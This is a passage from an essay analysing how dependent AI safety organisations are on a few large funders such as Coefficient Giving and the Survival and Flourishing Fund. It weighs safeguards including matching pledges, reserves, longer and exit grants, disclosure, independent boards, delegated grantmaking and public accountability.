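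The same reasoning applies to AI safety. Suppose the field receives $100 million, of which Coefficient gives $72 million. If small organisations with combined budgets of $10 million take nothing from Coefficient, the others must together get 80% of their income from it. If every organisation limited Coefficient to half of its income, Coefficient could give only $28 million alongside the other funders' $28 million, and the field would lose 44% of its money.

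The argument is weaker under the 2026 projections. Coefficient's projected share is 54%, so a universal 50% cap would cost the field only about 8% of its money. The loss would be about a quarter if organisations can't get money from the OpenAI Foundation, which has no application process for this work.

Critics of the argument replied that it left out many donors who care about results but don't belong to the movement. Its author doubted that adding one such donor would change much, perhaps lowering the share from 89% to 85%. That may be right on average, but METR has raised money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Audacious Project, and it doesn't seem to depend on any one of them. Its work is probably easier to explain to a general foundation than abstract research on how AI agents reason. Several people thought this outside money was worth years of effort, partly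 because it doesn't take funding from other existential-risk work. One warned that new donors would also pull a charity towards their own interests.

Lightcone is another partial counterexample. After losing Open Philanthropy's support, it raised more than $1.1 million in a month. But it had warned that it might close, its website has many devoted readers, and it still relied heavily on SFF. Few research groups could make such an appeal, and none could repeat it every year.

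Organisations can also reduce dependence by spending less. A charity that gets half its income from one donor could do without that donor if it halved its costs, though it would also do much less work. Another option is to sell services. Lighthaven's clients paid $3.2 million in 2025, and paying customers show that somebody wants the service. But the people who would benefit most from preventing extinction haven't been born, so they can't pay for it. The most obvious customers for a group that tests AI models are the AI companies, but METR refuses their money.

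The author recommended looking for new funders, cutting some costs, selling services where it makes sense, and otherwise accepting the dependence for now. This was sensible advice for large organisations in 2024, but the averages don't show that any particular organisation is unable to reduce its dependence. Even an organisation that can't do so can give itself more time to recover from losing its main donor.

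### Matching pledges

A funder can also reward a charity for finding other donors. Coefficient Giving has occasionally made formal offers to match outside donations, and it has invited people who give more than $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about these offers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started a matching programme in 2025. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of the $34.33 million it recommended that year. SFF had awarded $0.88 million of the $9.7 million earlier as speculation grants. The table covers the other $8.83 million, and the last column shows how much outside money the organisations needed to raise to claim it all.

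| SFF pays for each outside dollar | Organisations | Pledged, $m | Outside money needed, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 4 | 2.27 | 9.09 |
| $0.75 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| $1 | 22 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| $1.50 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| $3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

They needed about $15.4 million in total. A matching rate works like a cap on SFF's share, but only of the matched money. SFF supplies half of that money at $1 for $1 and three quarters at $3 for $1, so a generous match can leave a charity very dependent on Tallinn.

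Applicants choose a matching rate between 0.25 and 4, a deadline, and a baseline amount they want as an ordinary grant. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that they also get extra weight in the round. The software computes each grant without matching, then estimates how much more valuable it would be with the outside money. If the outside money makes the grant 1.5 times as valuable, the software raises every recommender's curve for that applicant by half.

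#### Whether the money comes from new donors

The programme is meant to widen the range of donors, but its rules don't require new donors. Gifts from foundations and large philanthropists count, as do gifts promised before SFF announced the pledge, provided the money arrives afterwards. The donor doesn't have to know about the match. An applicant that already expects a large gift therefore has a good reason to ask for a match at a low rate, since it gets the extra weight without finding a new donor.

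FAR.AI, for example, could have used a grant from Coefficient to claim its whole match without becoming any less dependent on Coefficient. It needed about $2.9 million from outside donors to claim the $719,000 pledged to it. If Longterm Wiki's record is correct, Coefficient had just awarded it $28.675 million over three years, so a single year's payment could have been enough. Coefficient counted as an outside donor because Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round. Applicants may exclude particular donors from the match, but the published list doesn't show whether FAR.AI did.

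The 2026 round should be a better test. Its rules exclude gifts from matching if they come directly or indirectly from any funder of the round, and Moskovitz is now a funder. On a plain reading, grantees can no longer use money from Good Ventures to claim a match.

SFF doesn't appear to have published how much organisations claimed from the 2025 pledges or how many of the outside donors were new, although the last deadline passed on 30 September 2026. It could probably work out both, because organisations must send it copies of their donor acknowledgements and could mark which donors were giving for the first time. Lightcone's match was 25 cents per outside dollar on SFF's list, but it had changed by the time Lightcone appealed to the public, and Lightcone told donors half that rate.

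#### Open Philanthropy's match in 2023

There is better evidence from an older match. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement, with an offer to give each fund $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million, for about six months. It wouldn't match anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year or seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million, which presumably excluded Tallinn. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, the aim was to avoid making the funds more dependent on the existing large donors.

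The Long-Term Future Fund had claimed its full $3.5 million by 21 December, which implies $1.75 million in eligible donations. That is about $440,000 a month, compared with the $120,000 its managers had expected without extra effort. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million and expected to miss the deadline, though that still implies more than twice the donations it had expected.

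The match was probably only partly responsible. December is a good month for fundraising, and the Long-Term Future Fund had publicly warned that it was short of money. These figures also don't show how many donors were new or kept giving after the match ended. But Open Philanthropy's rules were much better designed for diversification than SFF's 2025 rules, because the field's largest donors couldn't supply the donations to be matched.

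#### The risk for the charity

A matching pledge can make a charity's income less stable in the short term. SFF recommended $1.014 million for PIBBSS in 2025, but $994,000 was a match. If PIBBSS raised only half the outside money needed for the full match, it would also lose $497,000 from SFF. A standard grant would have let PIBBSS plan its year, though it might have been smaller without the extra weight given to matching pledges. SFF also describes the pledges as non-binding, and it pays nothing for a quarter in which an organisation earns less than $10,000 in matching funds. An organisation with a 25-cent match must raise $40,000 in a quarter to reach that minimum.

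### Reserves, long grants and exit grants

Reserves protect a charity whichever donor leaves. If it has *r* months of spending in the bank and loses a donor who supplied a share *d* of its income, the reserves last *r*/*d* months, provided everyone else keeps giving. Six months of reserves last seven and a half months if the donor supplied 80% of income, and a year if the donor supplied 50%. In the 80% case, the charity can make them last a year by immediately cutting its costs by 30%.

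A charity that hoped to use SFF to replace a donor who provided 80% of its funding might wait ten months for a decision and payment, so it would need about eight months of reserves to avoid cuts. Lightcone had less than one month of reserves when it appealed to the public in 2024.

A charity that spends $3 million a year needs a reserve of $2 million to cover eight months, and would take more than 13 years to build it by saving $150,000 a year. In practice, the main donor usually has to agree to pay for the reserve, but a donor who looks at the charity's bank balance before deciding on a grant may instead give less. A reserve also offers less protection if the charity is afraid to spend it, as happened to charities with unspent Future Fund grants after FTX failed.

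#### Longer grants with fewer conditions

A multi-year grant gives similar protection without a large bank balance. At any given time, a one-year grant has an average of six months left, and a three-year grant has eighteen. Coefficient has given BlueDot and Epoch AI three years of support, and CSET's first grant lasted five years. SFF usually recommends funding for one year at a time, and a new panel makes the next decision.

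The danger returns near the end of the grant. A donor could avoid this by adding another year to a three-year grant every year, so that the charity always has at least two years of funding ahead. A donor who wanted to leave could stop adding years. But a signed promise is worth much less if the donor goes bankrupt, as Bankman-Fried's grantees found.

Unrestricted money also makes a charity more independent, because the charity can change its research plans without asking permission. But it can make a nervous donor more likely to leave. Moskovitz felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, and an unrestricted grant contributes to everything an organisation does. A grant restricted to technical AI safety might let such a donor keep supporting a group whose work on digital minds makes him uncomfortable. But according to Habryka, Good Ventures sometimes stopped funding the whole group anyway.

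#### A last payment

Exit grants apply once a donor has decided to leave. Suppose a charity loses a donor who gave $2.4 million a year and replaces the money at a steady pace over 12 months. The gap starts at $200,000 a month and shrinks to nothing, so an exit grant of $1.2 million would cover it. If other donors only ever replace half the money, covering the first year takes $1.8 million. In that case, if the departing donor supplied 80% of the charity's budget, the charity must still shrink by 40% by the end of the year.

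Lightcone got an exit grant in 2023, but grantees that lost support in 2024 had no public promise of one and depended on Good Ventures' goodwill. Charities would be safer with a clause in the original grant agreement, which could entitle them to six or twelve months of final support if the donor left for reasons unrelated to their performance. Such a clause wouldn't have helped much when FTX went bankrupt.

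These three safeguards protect stability. They also make independence a little easier, since a charity with a year of guaranteed income can publish a finding its donor dislikes and still have time to look for another donor. They have almost no effect on priorities, because they only help organisations that donors already fund.

### Published funder lists

A list of funders lets readers judge a group's advice with its donors in mind, but names alone aren't enough. A reader can't tell from METR's list, for example, how much of the money originally came from Moskovitz. A more useful list would give each funder's rough share of income and name the original donor behind any intermediary. A senator's office could then see that several think tanks it trusted had the same main funder.

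Funders' own records can help, but some have become less detailed. Open Philanthropy published in-depth accounts of most of its grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default, according to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. A short entry still shows that a charity received the money, but it is less useful to another donor who wants to know why the grant seemed worth making, or to a researcher looking for a pattern in what Open Philanthropy rejected.

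Disclosure can also bring in money. After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published a list of further grants it would have recommended with a larger budget, so that other donors could fund them. New donors can use the recommenders' work without joining a round, though they also inherit the recommenders' blind spots.

Concealing funding links seems riskier for small policy groups than disclosing them, because critics eventually traced most of the links in Washington anyway, and a group that had already published them would have had less to explain. These groups still have good reasons to hesitate before publishing more about their funding, since Cruz and OpenAI both used questions about funding to pressure organisations they disagreed with. Disclosure also does not reduce a charity's dependence on its donors.

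### Conflict-of-interest rules

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the people who make grant decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers grant investigations, gifts and staff members' personal investments. Rules like these can stop a programme officer from recommending a grant to a relative's employer. But Moskovitz and Tallinn, who supply the money, would still have an interest in Anthropic's success even if no staff member had a conflict.

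Recusal usually does little harm to an organisation with many possible supporters. If six SFF recommenders each have a 20% chance of championing an applicant, the chance that at least one does is 74%. With one of them recused, it falls to 67%. Recusal by a dominant funder can do much more harm. One critic attributed Open Philanthropy's lack of support for the Alignment Research Center to conflicts of interest. If Coefficient had refused an AI safety group because of such conflicts in 2025, the group would have lost access to about 72% of the field's money.

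A dominant funder could instead pass such applications, along with a budget for them, to an independent grantmaker such as Longview. The funder's staff would stay out of the decision, and applicants would still have a fair chance of funding. To reassure outsiders, the funder would have to publish how often it did this.

### Boards independent of donors

EA Funds, which runs the two funds that Open Philanthropy matched, shows how closely a donor and a grantee can become tied. In 2023 the chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly met the head of EA Funds to advise him on strategy. Open Philanthropy had also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year, which were then about $700,000 a year.

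EA Funds and Open Philanthropy agreed to separate. The two chairs would step down, another board member would take over Zabel's meetings, and the match would replace fixed grants. EA Funds hoped this would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The separation was incomplete because the new rule applied only to chairs, so other fund managers could still work for both organisations. The head of EA Funds had no explicit plan to represent a wider range of views, though he expected the funds to make some decisions differently from Open Philanthropy.

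Independence made the two funds harder to finance and staff. Even with the match, EA Funds expected them to be about $7.4 million short of what they needed over six months to support the projects they thought worth funding. They also had to find new chairs, and both EA Funds and Open Philanthropy had found it hard to hire good grantmakers.

An independent board can refuse a grant, set a cap or back a researcher whose findings upset the donor, but it can't replace the donor's money. A board that knows the charity would close without Good Ventures has much the same incentives as one that Good Ventures appointed, so board independence works best alongside reserves.

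### Delegated grantmaking

Delegation is the main safeguard aimed at priorities. SFF's recommenders, the Future Fund's regrantors and the evaluators at Lightcone Commons could all fund projects that the donor would never have found. But a donor can normally end the arrangement and take the delegated money back, and the money disappears if the donor goes bankrupt, as happened to the Future Fund's regrantors.

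A donor could fix this by giving the money away permanently. An independent grantmaker with a $1 billion endowment could spend 5% a year, or $50 million, which is more than SFF distributed in 2025. With diversified investments, it could keep operating after its founder lost interest or went bankrupt, unless a court ruled that the original gift could be recovered. Splitting the money among four such grantmakers would also protect applicants from one team's mistakes, though the grantmakers would duplicate some work.

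It is hard to persuade a donor to do this. Moskovitz dropped his own proposal of this kind because his team expected critics to blame him anyway. The team was probably right, but critics also blamed him for grants he did control, so he would mainly have lost the power to prevent such grants.

### Accountability to the public

The safeguards described so far protect charities from donors, or donors from their own mistakes. Some political philosophers ask the broader question of why a rich person should have so much influence over matters that affect everyone. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich argues that large foundations are a form of private power with unusually little accountability. Customers can leave a company and voters can remove a government, but people who dislike a foundation's choices can do very little, and its grantees have reasons not to criticise it. Taxpayers also subsidise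 the gifts through deductions.

Reich would keep foundations, which he thinks can justify their privileges through what he calls discovery. Companies want profits fairly soon and politicians want to win the next election, whereas a foundation can pay for a risky experiment that may take decades. If the experiment works, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it. He would also change the tax subsidy for donations, which favours people in higher tax brackets, so that ordinary donors have a more equal say in which causes the public supports.

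Open Philanthropy's early funding of AI control fits this argument well, since a British government institute later took up the subject. The argument fits less well in Washington. It relies on the public's judgement to check the donor's experiment, but Open Philanthropy also paid for think tanks and fellows who advised the officials making that judgement. A government's decision to adopt a policy is weaker evidence of public approval when the policy's funder helped to staff the government.

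In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that philanthropy can put donors in a superior position over other citizens even when the gifts do a lot of good. A donor may be paternalistic, for example, by attaching conditions because he trusts his own judgement more than the recipients'. On this view, good results alone don't justify how a donor achieved them. Her argument favours limiting how closely, and for how long, donors can direct their money, and it favours gifts that leave recipients in charge.

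Applied to existential risk, this would support long unrestricted grants and endowed grantmakers, even if Coefficient's staff could choose slightly better projects. The recipients are harder to identify here, because a charity's staff receive the grant but the work is supposed to protect everyone alive and many people who don't exist yet. Giving MIRI or CSET full control of its money would make it more independent of its donor, but no more accountable to the people its work is supposed to protect.

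Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to consider the field's policy proposals before governments did. A large donor could ask a randomly chosen panel to review its policy grants every few years and promise to answer the panel's criticisms in public. The panel wouldn't need a veto. With one, it might well have rejected AI safety in 2015, when few people took the subject seriously, and the case for private philanthropy depends partly on its freedom to back unpopular ideas. That defence is stronger for research than for lobbying, because a mistaken research grant mostly wastes the donor's money, while lobbying can lead to a mistaken law that binds people who had no say in who paid for the advice.
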